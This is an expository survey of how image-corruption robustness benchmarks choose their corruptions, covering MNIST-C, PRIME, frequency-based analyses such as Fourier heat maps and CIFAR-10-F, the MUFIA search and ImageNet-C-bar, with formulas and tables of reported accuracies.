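A good score may mean more when a method achieves it without training on the benchmark's fifteen corruptions. Rusak and colleagues trained a network on digits with added Gaussian noise, which is not one of the fifteen, and its mean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 92.4%. Accuracy on fog rose from 50% to 91%, although accuracy on translated digits stayed at about 56%. They report the noise strength that scored best on MNIST-C, which inflates the result somewhat, but the 41-point gain on fog is far too large to explain that way. For at least some networks, training on one well-chosen alteration can evidently help more than training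 on 30 miscellaneous ones.

### Where the principles pull apart

Canny edges are hard to defend as realistic. Mu and Gilmer list them as a "physical modification", together with spatter, dotted lines and zigzags. Dirt or a stray pen can mark a digit, but it's hard to think of an accident that replaces each pen stroke with its outline. The nearest real case is probably a hollow numeral, which is a style of writing, not damage. The stripe, listed as an environmental factor, is also hard to defend, because a shadow darkens part of a page but doesn't turn black ink white.

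Canny edges satisfy the other principles well. They are the second most damaging corruption for the ordinary network, they look unlike anything else in the set, and most people would still recognise the digits. Dropping them would raise the network's mean accuracy from 90.7% to 92.4%. But defocus blur would probably be more useful for predicting errors on scanned forms.

Non-triviality also depends on which networks the builder tests. Rusak and colleagues report three networks with ordinary training that score between 98.8% and 99.5% on clean images but 23%, 50% and 79% on fog. Mu and Gilmer's network scored 91.7% on fog. Fog could therefore look like an essential test or a fairly mild one. Later network designs might also do worse on corruptions rejected as too easy in 2019, or make the hard ones trivial.

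Later benchmark builders have reused MNIST-C's operations more faithfully than its selection principles. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) does apply something like non-triviality. It takes the MNIST-C corruptions, leaves out settings that create almost no uncertainty about the label, and keeps 30 combinations of corruption and strength. But it leaves those settings out because it studies training on wrong labels, and settings that cause no confusion are of no use for that.

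In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) built a benchmark for handwritten Tamil characters from nine established kinds of corruption and one new one, stroke thinning. Their thinning algorithm reduces each stroke to a line one pixel wide, then thickens it by a chosen amount. This is a sensible addition for handwriting because a dry pen can have a similar effect. They give no test for selecting the other nine, five of which are operations that Mu and Gilmer had considered and dropped. The two mildest levels of "scale" also don't reduce the resolution, and the two strongest levels of stroke thinning are identical.

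The name "MNIST-C" now refers to more than one set of corruptions. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) reports results on "MNIST-C", but its version applies ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions to MNIST at five severities. Only six of these are among Mu and Gilmer's fifteen, and translation and Canny edges are both missing, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

### PRIME: a formal model of the pool

Mu and Gilmer's pool is a list, and someone can always add to a list. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, tried to replace it with a mathematical description of corruptions in general. They build each corrupted image from three basic transformations, or primitives: a spectral one, $\omega$, which filters the image; a spatial one, $\tau$, which moves its pixels; and a colour one, $\gamma$. The model contains every image of the form

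$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\; g_1^i \circ \cdots \circ g_m^i(x), \qquad g_j^i \in \{\omega, \tau, \gamma\}$$

Each term applies up to $m$ primitives one after another, and the weights $\lambda_i$ blend the results. The primitives themselves are random:

$$\omega(x) = x * (\delta + \omega'), \qquad \tau(x)(r) = x(r + \tau'(r)), \qquad \gamma(x)(r) = x(r) + \sum_{n=0}^{K} \beta_n \sin(\pi n\, x(r))$$

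Here $\delta$ is the filter that leaves an image unchanged and $\omega'$ a small random filter added to it. The random field $\tau'$ gives the distance and direction in which each pixel moves, and the random numbers $\beta_n$ bend the colour scale. (The spectral primitive is related to the analysis of corruptions by spatial frequency.)

Modas and colleagues choose the probabilities by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that meets the stated constraints. The constraints are an average strength $\sigma^2$, a degree of smoothness $K$ and boundary conditions, such as keeping pixels on the image border in place. For the filter, fixing the average squared size of its entries means that each entry is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$.

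The method makes three copies of a training image, alters each with up to three randomly chosen primitives at random strengths, and blends the copies with the original in random proportions. The results can resemble corruptions that nobody programmed. Blending warped copies can produce something like zoom blur, and the colour primitive can produce something like noise. When training used only the colour primitive, a network's accuracy on the noise corruptions of a 100-class version of ImageNet-C rose from 27.3% to 67.4%, although Modas and colleagues had added no noise.

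### What "coverage" means in PRIME

Modas and colleagues use "coverage" to mean how much of the space of possible corruptions random draws from the model reach. Maximum entropy guarantees good coverage only within each primitive, given its constraints. For corruptions in general, they rely on indirect evidence. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, made the 75 ImageNet-C versions of each, and used PRIME to generate 100 altered copies of each photograph. They then measured the distance from every ImageNet-C image to the nearest altered copy in the feature space of a separate network. The average distance was 0.0077 for PRIME and 0.0175 for AugMix, compared with 0.0254 for the clean photograph.

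PRIME clearly gets closer to ImageNet-C than AugMix does. But the comparison uses ImageNet-C to represent all corruptions, so it can't show that PRIME covers corruptions nobody has listed. Covering those was the reason for wanting a general model.

In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, a doctoral thesis that develops the same work, Modas (2022) calls formally identifying the space of meaning-preserving corruptions "an utmost challenge". No formal description of all common corruptions exists, so there is nothing to check a model against. The edge of the space is also hard to define because it lies where a corruption changes what an image shows, which is difficult to measure. Modas and colleagues set the maximum strengths by eye, much as Mu and Gilmer judged semantic invariance. On CIFAR-10, robustness was best at about a fifth of those maximum strengths.

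The model also leaves out objects that block the view, such as MNIST-C's dotted lines, though Modas suggests adding them. Its spatial primitive keeps border pixels in place, so it can't shift a whole image sideways, which is what MNIST-C's most damaging corruption does. Additive noise would fit the model's mathematics easily, but Modas and colleagues left it out because most corruption benchmarks forbid it in training.

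That last choice makes sense because they designed PRIME for training. A ResNet-50 trained with it reached 55.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.3% for AugMix. A researcher could also draw test images from the same model, but the entropy rule and strengths chosen by eye would set the weights in the average score, rather than how often corruptions really occur.

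## Choosing corruptions to cover the range of spatial frequencies

Corruptions also differ in the scale of the detail they disturb. Fog changes an image gradually over wide areas, while noise changes each pixel separately. A benchmark builder can therefore choose corruptions that together disturb every scale.

### Measuring which frequencies a corruption changes

The usual tool is the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each pattern has a direction and a spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Adding all the patterns together gives back the original image exactly. For a greyscale image $X$ of $d \times d$ pixels, the transform is

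$$\mathcal{F}(X)[u,v] = \sum_{m,n} X[m,n]\; e^{-2\pi i\,(um+vn)/d}$$

where $u$ and $v$ count the cycles along the two sides of the image. Each value is a complex number. Its size, or amplitude, gives the strength of the pattern, and its angle, or phase, gives the position of the stripes. The value at $u = v = 0$ has no stripes and sets the average brightness. In photographs the amplitudes are largest at low frequencies and fall steeply towards high ones, because most of a picture consists of surfaces that vary slowly.

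Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, applied the transform to the change that a corruption makes. They subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version, transformed the difference, took the amplitude at every frequency and averaged over the images:

$$S_C[u,v] = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(C(X) - X)[u,v]|\,\big]$$

On CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise has a flat spectrum, while the spectra of fog and contrast peak at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues call a corruption "high-frequency" relative to natural images, so Gaussian noise counts as high-frequency even though its spectrum is flat.

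Two of these spectra are easy to work out by hand. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards the image's mean brightness $\mu$. If a share $a$ of the contrast remains, then

$$C(X) - X = -(1-a)(X - \mu)$$

so the difference has the same spectrum as the photograph itself, scaled down and without the average brightness. Contrast is a low-frequency corruption only because photographs are mostly low-frequency. It weakens all the striped patterns by the same proportion.

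Blur multiplies each frequency component of an image $X$ by a factor $\hat{k}$, which is close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at high ones. The difference between the blurred and original images has amplitude $|1-\hat{k}|\,|\mathcal{F}(X)|$. Since $|1-\hat{k}|$ grows with frequency while $|\mathcal{F}(X)|$ shrinks, the change is often largest at middle frequencies.

To reduce a spectrum to one number, Yin and colleagues computed the fraction of high-frequency energy,

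$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

where $H$ is a filter that removes low frequencies. They averaged the fraction over all validation images and all five severities. For CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images, $H$ keeps a square of 27 × 27 components around the highest frequency. That is 729 of the 1,024 components, so evenly spread noise scores about 0.71.

### The Fourier heat map and the effects of noise training

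The spectrum describes a corruption, and the Fourier heat map describes a model. It takes four steps to make one:

1. Choose a frequency $(u,v)$ and build the striped pattern $U_{u,v}$ that contains only that frequency, scaled to length 1.
2. Add it to each test image at a fixed strength $v_0$ and with a random sign $r$, giving $X + r v_0 U_{u,v}$. Each colour channel gets its own random sign.
3. Record the model's error rate on these images.
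4. Repeat for every frequency and plot the error rates on a grid, with the lowest frequency in the centre.

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used 1,000 test images and a strength of 4. That strength shifts a typical pixel by about an eighth of the full brightness range, so the stripes are plainly visible.

An ordinarily trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise or on adversarial examples made networks much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C show a similar trade-off. The fifteen corruptions used here include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

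| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
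| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Mean of all fifteen | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 24 points and lowered it on contrast changes by 25. The pattern has exceptions, since the same training slightly lowered accuracy on motion blur and slightly raised it on snow.

Adversarial training raised mean accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened the mCE from 100 to 108. The mCE divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, which is only 5% on brightness but 46% on impulse noise. One percentage point of error on brightness therefore counts nine times as much as one on impulse noise. Adversarial training raised the error on brightness to 13% and the error on fog from 10% to 27%. Without those two corruptions, its mCE would be 84, better than the ordinary network's 100, so whether adversarial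 training helped depends on how much weight brightness and fog should get.

Yin and colleagues found more direct support for the frequency explanation by filtering out high frequencies before images reached a network trained without noise. Accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur, but fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) reports a similar trade-off after directly changing which frequencies a model's output is sensitive to. A bias towards low frequencies improved robustness in some settings but made low-frequency noise more harmful.

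This trade-off can be avoided, though. AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations found by automated search, improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations so that models would not train on corruptions used in the test.

### The case for covering every band

If frequency does explain these trade-offs, a benchmark of mostly noise corruptions would reward a model for becoming less sensitive to high frequencies and would miss what the model lost on fog. A benchmark of mostly weather corruptions would do the reverse. The obvious remedy is to include corruptions from every part of the spectrum, so that a model can't improve its score just by moving its weakness from one band to another.

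Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, made this argument and sorted the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C into three groups by how similar their spectra looked:

- low: brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast;
- middle: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur, and elastic transformation;
- high: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, pixelation and JPEG compression.

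Each group has five corruptions, so by this count the original list of fifteen was already balanced. Applying the same groups to the accuracies of Yin and colleagues, with speckle noise in the high group and Gaussian blur in the middle one, gives these averages:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (4 corruptions) | 88.1 | 77.4 | 79.8 | 93.9 |
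| Middle (6) | 76.9 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 86.5 |
| High (5) | 69.1 | 89.5 | 80.8 | 79.5 |
| Equal weight for each group | 78.0 | 82.7 | 80.8 | 86.6 |

Weighting the three groups equally changes the overall averages by less than a point and doesn't change the ranking of the four methods. The separate rows are more useful because they show that noise training makes results on low-frequency corruptions eleven points worse, which can't be seen in a single average. If the middle and high groups split the remaining weight equally, noise training beats ordinary training as long as low-frequency corruptions make up less than about 54% of the total weight.

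Sun and colleagues studied classifiers that label many noisy copies of an image and take the most common answer. This makes it possible to certify a radius within which no change to the pixels can alter the prediction. They scored the classifiers by average certified radius rather than accuracy, counting a wrong answer as zero. On CIFAR-10-C, the basic noise-trained model scored 0.435 on the high-frequency corruptions, 0.353 on the middle group and 0.301 on the low group.

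But the differences within the low-frequency group are much bigger than those between groups. The same model had a radius of 0.137 on contrast and 0.439 on brightness. A benchmark could use either one to cover the low frequencies, and readers would get opposite impressions of the model depending on which it used.

Which frequency group a corruption belongs in is also open to dispute. *FastDINOv2* (2025) puts snow in the middle group. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues, 2026) describes JPEG compression as mid-frequency and motion blur as high-frequency. The cut-off for low frequencies varies too. On 32 × 32 images, the filter of Yin and colleagues treats 295 of the 1,024 components as low, whereas the rule $|u|+|v| \le 8$ in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) includes only 145.

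Agreeing on the boundaries between frequency bands would not settle what counts as even coverage. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) divides the spectrum of a 224 × 224 image into six bands, most of which span one octave, a doubling of frequency. The top band, which covers fine detail, runs from 56 to 112 cycles per image. Using one test per band would put a sixth of the tests in the top band, spacing tests equally along the frequency scale would put half there, and spreading them equally over all the wave patterns up to 112 cycles would put about three quarters there. All three are reasonable definitions of even coverage.

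### CIFAR-10-F: a test set built from frequencies

Sorting existing corruptions leaves gaps, because no familiar corruption disturbs just one narrow band. Sun and colleagues therefore generated noise with a chosen spectrum and added it to the CIFAR test images. The result is CIFAR-10-F, with a matching CIFAR-100-F. They set the amplitude of the noise at frequency $f$ to

$$\delta(f) = \frac{P(f)}{(|f - f_c| + 1)^{\alpha}} \cdot \mathrm{U}(0.8,\,1.2)$$

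Here $f_c$ is the central frequency and $\alpha$ controls how tightly the noise clusters around it. $P(f)$ follows the clean image's amplitudes between a lower and an upper limit, so frequencies with larger amplitudes in the image receive more noise. The last factor is a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. The phases are completely random. After transforming the noise back into pixels, Sun and colleagues scaled it to a fixed total strength $\epsilon$ and added it to the image.

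They used 16 central frequencies, four values of $\alpha$ (0.5, 1, 2 and 3) and three strengths (8, 10 and 12), for a total of 192 test sets. With $\alpha = 3$, the second factor reduces the amplitude to an eighth one step away from the centre. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it only reduces the amplitude to a quarter, even fifteen steps away, so those sets contain noise at every frequency and separate the bands poorly.

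The sets did reveal differences that an average would hide. Sun and colleagues plotted the certified radius against the central frequency and found that AugMix was better at low frequencies and plain noise training at high ones, with the two curves crossing in the middle of the spectrum.

FourierMix, the training method introduced by Sun and colleagues, did best. It alters the amplitudes and phases of training images across the whole spectrum, and its average radius on CIFAR-10-F was 11.8% larger than that of AugMix with the same additional training objective. CIFAR-10-F favours FourierMix because both are based on the same idea, though Sun and colleagues reply that the two use different formulas and produce different-looking images. The advantage was much smaller on ImageNet-C, where the best version of FourierMix had a mean radius of 0.399, compared with 0.395 for the best noise-trained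 model without it.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) uses a simpler version of this test, confining random noise to one frequency band at a time to compare a new training method with a baseline. With noise near the highest frequency, the new method lost 12.2 points of accuracy and the baseline lost 29.6, but the gap was smaller in the lower half of the spectrum. A benchmark with only high-frequency noise would therefore have exaggerated the improvement.

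### Searching for harmful combinations

Real damage can affect several frequency bands at once, as when a photograph is both blurred and too dark. Testing every combination would take a very large number of test sets. *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions* (Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard, 2023) replaces the fixed list with an algorithm, MUFIA, that searches for a harmful combination for each image and model.

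MUFIA separates an image's brightness from its colour and leaves the colour alone. It splits the brightness into square blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG also uses. It then multiplies the frequencies in every block by the same table of factors, $Q$. A factor above 1 strengthens a frequency and a factor below 1 weakens it. Over 100 rounds, the algorithm adjusts $Q$ to minimise

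$$\max\big(\cos(f(\hat{x}), c) + \kappa,\ 0\big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(D(\hat{x}), D(x))\big)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the altered image, $c$ the correct label and $D$ the cosine transform. The first term pushes the model's output away from the correct label, and the second keeps the altered image's frequencies similar to the original's. The constants $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ set the balance.

The search greatly reduced the accuracy of most models. An AugMix network that scored 89% on CIFAR-10-C fell to 0%, and a PRIME network that scored 56% on ImageNet-C fell below 1%. The most resistant model was CARD, an ensemble of networks with most of their connections removed, which fell from 93% on CIFAR-10-C to 39%. The altered pictures mostly show mild blurring or a change in brightness. They are about as far from the originals as the common corruptions are, by a standard measure of perceived difference.

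These results show that a model can score well on a fixed list of corruptions and still fail badly on others, but they don't estimate corruption robustness. Like an adversarial attack, MUFIA searches for each model's worst case, so different models are tested on different corruptions. It also covers a limited range of corruptions. For example, it cannot add independent noise, because it only multiplies the frequencies that an image already contains.

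A benchmark builder may find the tables of factors more useful than the scores. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the search mostly changed high frequencies and left low ones nearly intact, except against CARD. On ImageNet, it had to change low frequencies for every model. Machiraju and colleagues concluded that the frequencies a model is vulnerable to depend on the images as well as on the training method.

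### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If the spectrum were enough to describe a corruption, training on one corruption should help with any other that has the same spectrum. Yin and colleagues tested this with fog. They measured the typical strength $\sigma_{u,v}$ of fog at each frequency and generated random noise to match:

$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{u,v} \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{u,v}^2)\, U_{u,v}$$

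They then trained a network on images with this noise and tested it on ordinary fog.

| Accuracy on fog (%) | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Training with fog noise lowered accuracy on fog at every severity, by 5 points at the mildest and 28 at the strongest. The network's heat map showed better resistance to low-frequency stripes, but that resistance did not carry over to fog.

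Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies matter more to a network than high ones. Photographs contain most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can ignore fine detail but not broad structure. In their filtering experiments, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

Another likely reason is that the average spectrum omits phase, which determines where things are in an image. Lowering the contrast changes the image by $-(1-a)(X-\mu)$, which is a faint negative of the photograph with every edge in place. Noise with random phases can have the same average amplitudes, but it covers a toucan with light and dark blotches, whereas lowering the contrast makes the toucan paler. A network that classifies the blotchy toucan correctly may still misclassify the pale one. The noise in CIFAR-10-F also has random phases, so good results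 on its low-frequency sets are weak evidence of robustness to fog.

The amplitude spectrum also omits a corruption's position in the image. A bright smear has the same amplitude spectrum whether it lies in the corner of a bird photograph or over the bird's head, as long as it isn't cut off at the edge and doesn't saturate the pixels. But it is likely to hide features the model uses to identify the bird only when it covers the head.

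Averaging over images loses even more information, because a corruption can affect pictures differently. JPEG compression does little to a clear sky and much more to foliage. The size of a difference also doesn't show whether a corruption added detail or removed it, so blur and noise can both count as "high-frequency" although they have opposite effects on fine detail. *FSANet* (2026) compared the energy in the upper half of the frequency range before and after corrupting 100 images. Blur and JPEG compression reduced it, while noise, rain and low light increased it.

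Training on low-frequency changes can still help when they resemble the corruption more closely. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) trained an AugMix network further on images with altered contrast. Its errors on fog, frost and brightness fell, and its error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. Changing the contrast leaves a photograph's edges in place, which fits the explanation from phase. The benefits extended beyond the low band, since some noise errors also fell, but blur errors rose.

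The trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog also depends on the training recipe. Yin and colleagues found that training on noise lowered ImageNet accuracy on fog from 57% to 47%. In *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing*, Heinonen, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2025) trained an existing network further on a mixture of noisy, blurred and unaltered images, using less certain labels for more heavily corrupted images. Without any other augmentation, the error on fog fell by 4.4 points and the error on contrast by 2.5. Frequency therefore seems useful for diagnosing why a particular model fails, but two corruptions in the same frequency band are not necessarily interchangeable.

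### The same band can matter differently to another dataset

Most of this evidence comes from photographs of objects, which a network can often recognise by their shape. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (June 2026), Şirin, Hou and colleagues examined tasks that depend mainly on fine patterns, such as classifying fabrics, types of ground, and tissue under a microscope. They reported that the mildest ImageNet-C fog reduced accuracy on such tasks by as much as 70%. The same severity had little effect on CIFAR-10, where the drop became visible at severities 2 and 3.

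Şirin and colleagues found that fog can reduce accuracy even when the useful information is in fine texture, because the networks relied instead on a few of the lowest frequencies, which contain background cues such as shading. When they removed those frequencies from both the training and the test images, accuracy improved by up to 40% under fog and by up to 10% on undamaged images. Gaussian blur, which they class as high-frequency, had done little harm to the original networks.

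The CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and the tissue, fabric and ground images are 224, so the comparison between shape and texture is also one between image sizes. But image size is unlikely to explain the result. When Şirin and colleagues shrank the ground images to 56 pixels, accuracy depended more on low frequencies, with the lowest frequency's contribution rising from 28% to 47%.

When a model answers questions about images, its sensitivity to a corruption can depend on how the question is worded. Bucarelli and colleagues mapped the image regions a model drew on for each question, took the map's Fourier transform, and multiplied it band by band with each corruption's spectrum to measure their overlap. The model's confidence in the correct answer tended to change more when the overlap was larger. Questions about fine details concentrated the map's spectrum in fewer bands, while adding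 polite filler to a question spread it over more.

They also found that most of their 78 corruptions were low-frequency, and that high-frequency corruptions had the smallest effect in three of their four experiments. Part of the low-frequency majority comes from how frequency was measured, because any corruption that fades a photograph has the photograph's own spectrum, which is mostly low-frequency. Still, if a benchmark gave every band equal weight, many of its tests would use corruptions that hardly affect these models.

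Covering the frequency bands equally therefore has different consequences for different users. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was weakest in the high-frequency band, whereas mild fog was enough to make some of the texture classifiers fail.

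## ImageNet-C-bar: corruptions chosen to be unlike an existing benchmark

Researchers who use ImageNet-C are supposed to keep its corruptions out of their training data. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argued that this is not enough, because an alteration applied to training images can look like a test corruption without using the same algorithm. They therefore built a second benchmark, ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ (ImageNet-C-bar), from corruptions as unlike ImageNet-C's as possible.

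### How an augmentation can imitate a test corruption

Mintun and colleagues first trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one basic type of alteration, such as shifting the picture or changing its colours. During training, they overlaid several randomly altered copies of each image. None of the networks was trained on motion blur, but those trained with geometric alterations did much better on motion-blurred test images than a network trained on clean images. Colour alterations didn't help. The geometric alterations probably helped because a photograph overlaid with slightly shifted copies of itself looks a lot like one with motion blur.

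AugMix also blends altered copies of an image, so it may get the same kind of help. In their work on PRIME, Modas and colleagues show that when AugMix mixes shifted and sheared copies with the original, the result can resemble defocus blur or motion blur. On CIFAR-10, mixing in a "solarized" copy, in which the brightest pixels are inverted, produces something like impulse noise. All three corruptions are in ImageNet-C, though AugMix has no blur or noise operations.

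### A distance between transforms

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues represent each image transform, whether an augmentation or a corruption, as a point in a feature space. They start with a classifier trained with only the default augmentation for its task, so that it has not learned from the transforms they want to compare. Let $\hat{f}(x)$ be the vector of values in its last hidden layer for an image $x$. They apply a transform $t$ to a fixed random set of images $D_S$ and average the resulting vectors:

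$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_S}\big[\hat{f}(t(x))\big]$$

The distance between two transforms is the ordinary straight-line distance between their vectors.

An augmentation scheme is a whole distribution of transforms, $p_a$, and so is a corruption with random settings, $p_c$. The obvious way to compare them is to measure the distance between their averages, which Mintun and colleagues call MMD, for maximal mean discrepancy:

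$$d_{\text{MMD}}(p_a, p_c) = \|\mu_a - \mu_c\|$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the average vector of the transforms in the augmentation scheme, and $\mu_c$ that of the corruption. This distance turns out to be a poor guide to robustness. Suppose that a share $q$ of the training alterations are impulse noise and the rest are motion blur, and that $\mu_I$ and $\mu_B$ are the average vectors of the two. The scheme's average is $q\mu_I + (1-q)\mu_B$, so its distance from impulse noise is

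$$(1-q)\,\|\mu_B - \mu_I\|$$

This distance grows linearly as the share of impulse noise in the mixture falls. But when Mintun and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. Apparently a network needs only a few examples of a corruption to learn to handle it.

They therefore proposed the minimal sample distance (MSD). It uses a finite sample $A$ of transforms from the augmentation scheme and measures how close the nearest one comes to the average corruption:

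$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A}\|f(a) - \mu_c\|$$

If 0.1% of a scheme's transforms are impulse noise, a sample of 100,000 transforms contains about 100 examples of it, so the scheme's minimal sample distance to impulse noise is small. A varied scheme can be close to many corruptions by this measure, even though its average is far from all of them.

### Does the distance predict errors?

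Mintun and colleagues tested the measure with nine basic alterations, five geometric and four to do with colour. Each subset of the nine defines an augmentation scheme, which gives $2^9 = 512$ schemes. For each scheme, they measured its distance to the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and the error of a network trained with it. They compared the two using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking the schemes by distance and by error gives the same order, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

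The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. It was much lower for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that the averaged features represent brightness badly because it varies so much between photographs. When the features came from a different network, the same three corruptions had the lowest correlations, but only ten of the 15 were above 0.6.

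The measure partly failed for fog. The correlation over the 512 schemes was 0.68, but fog's distance from AutoAugment did not predict how well AutoAugment handled it. The measure gave plausible results for published methods in general, with at least one surprise. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, was close to the noise corruptions, as expected, but also to glass blur. Glass blur moves pixels around at random, which may make it more like noise than like the other blurs.

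Such a correlation could have other causes. A scheme with a larger number of basic alterations has more chances to produce something close to any given corruption, and it may also make a network more robust in ways unrelated to resemblance. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) explains the benefits of augmentation through flat minima, which are settings of a network's weights where small changes to the weights hardly affect its error. On that account, augmentation could help without resembling the test corruptions.

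Two other results support the resemblance explanation more directly. Adding solarizing to a scheme greatly reduced its distance to impulse noise but barely changed its distance to motion blur, while adding sideways shifts did the opposite, so the distance does not depend only on the number of alterations. Mintun and colleagues also drew 100,000 transforms from AugMix and sorted them by their distance to CIFAR-10-C. A network trained on about 100 of the closest was about one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than one trained with standard AugMix, which would use about 5 million different transforms. Training on the most distant transforms lowered accuracy by about five points. All these transforms came from AugMix, so a difference in the basic alterations can't explain the result.

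Modas and colleagues took the close resemblance between PRIME's training images and ImageNet-C's images as a sign of good coverage. If such resemblance lowers error, it is also a reason to suspect that PRIME is less robust to other corruptions than its ImageNet-C results suggest.

### Choosing ten corruptions from thirty

For the new benchmark, Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 candidate corruptions from image filters and noise generators they found online. These include warps, blurs, colour distortions, added noise and effects that hide parts of the picture. Each has ten strengths, all chosen so that a person can still interpret the image.

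Picking the ten most distant corruptions directly would have favoured the most destructive ones, since heavier damage tends to move an image farther in feature space. Mintun and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty first:

1. They grouped each corruption's strengths into sets of five whose errors were spread out roughly as in ImageNet-C.
2. They assembled 100,000 trial benchmarks of ten corruptions each, and required an ordinary network's average error on each to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
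3. They measured the distance between each trial benchmark and ImageNet-C.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to that distance on average, and kept the top ten.

The distance in the third step is

$$d(C_{\text{new}}, C_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \in C_{\text{new}}}\Big[\min_{c' \in C_{\text{old}}} d_{\text{MMD}}(c, c')\Big]$$

where $C_{\text{new}}$ and $C_{\text{old}}$ are the corruptions of the trial benchmark and of ImageNet-C, with each severity counted separately. The minimum means that a new corruption scores well only if it is far from everything in ImageNet-C. The formula uses the distance between averages, not the minimal sample distance. That seems reasonable here, because a single corruption at a single severity varies much less than an augmentation scheme does.

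The ten selected corruptions are blue noise, brown noise, plasma noise, Perlin noise, a checkerboard, concentric sine waves, single-frequency stripes, "sparkles", "inverse sparkles" and "caustic refraction", which warps the image as if it were seen through rippling water. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they did not choose corruptions to make particular methods do badly.

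The same procedure, applied to CIFAR-10 with the same 30 candidates, selected a different set of ten. Only five corruptions are in both sets: blue noise, brown noise, the checkerboard and the two kinds of sparkles. The corruptions that count as most unlike the old benchmark therefore depend on the images and on the network that supplies the features. As with MNIST-C, results on the large-image and small-image versions come from different tests.

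### What happened to the scores

The table gives average error rates for a ResNet-50 with different training methods. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through image-processing networks with perturbed weights. The third column of figures is each method's improvement on ImageNet-C-bar divided by its improvement on ImageNet-C, both relative to ordinary training. The last column is the average over the nine corruptions other than blue noise.

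| Training method | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Share of improvement kept | ImageNet-C-bar without blue noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | 56.5 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% | 55.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% | 55.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% | 56.2 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% | 53.5 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% | 55.9 |
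| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% | 52.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% | 49.8 |

Mintun and colleagues took the ANT and DeepAugment models from earlier papers that used other training settings, so the shares for these models are approximate. They corrupted the images in memory, which avoids the extra JPEG compression in ImageNet-C's published files.

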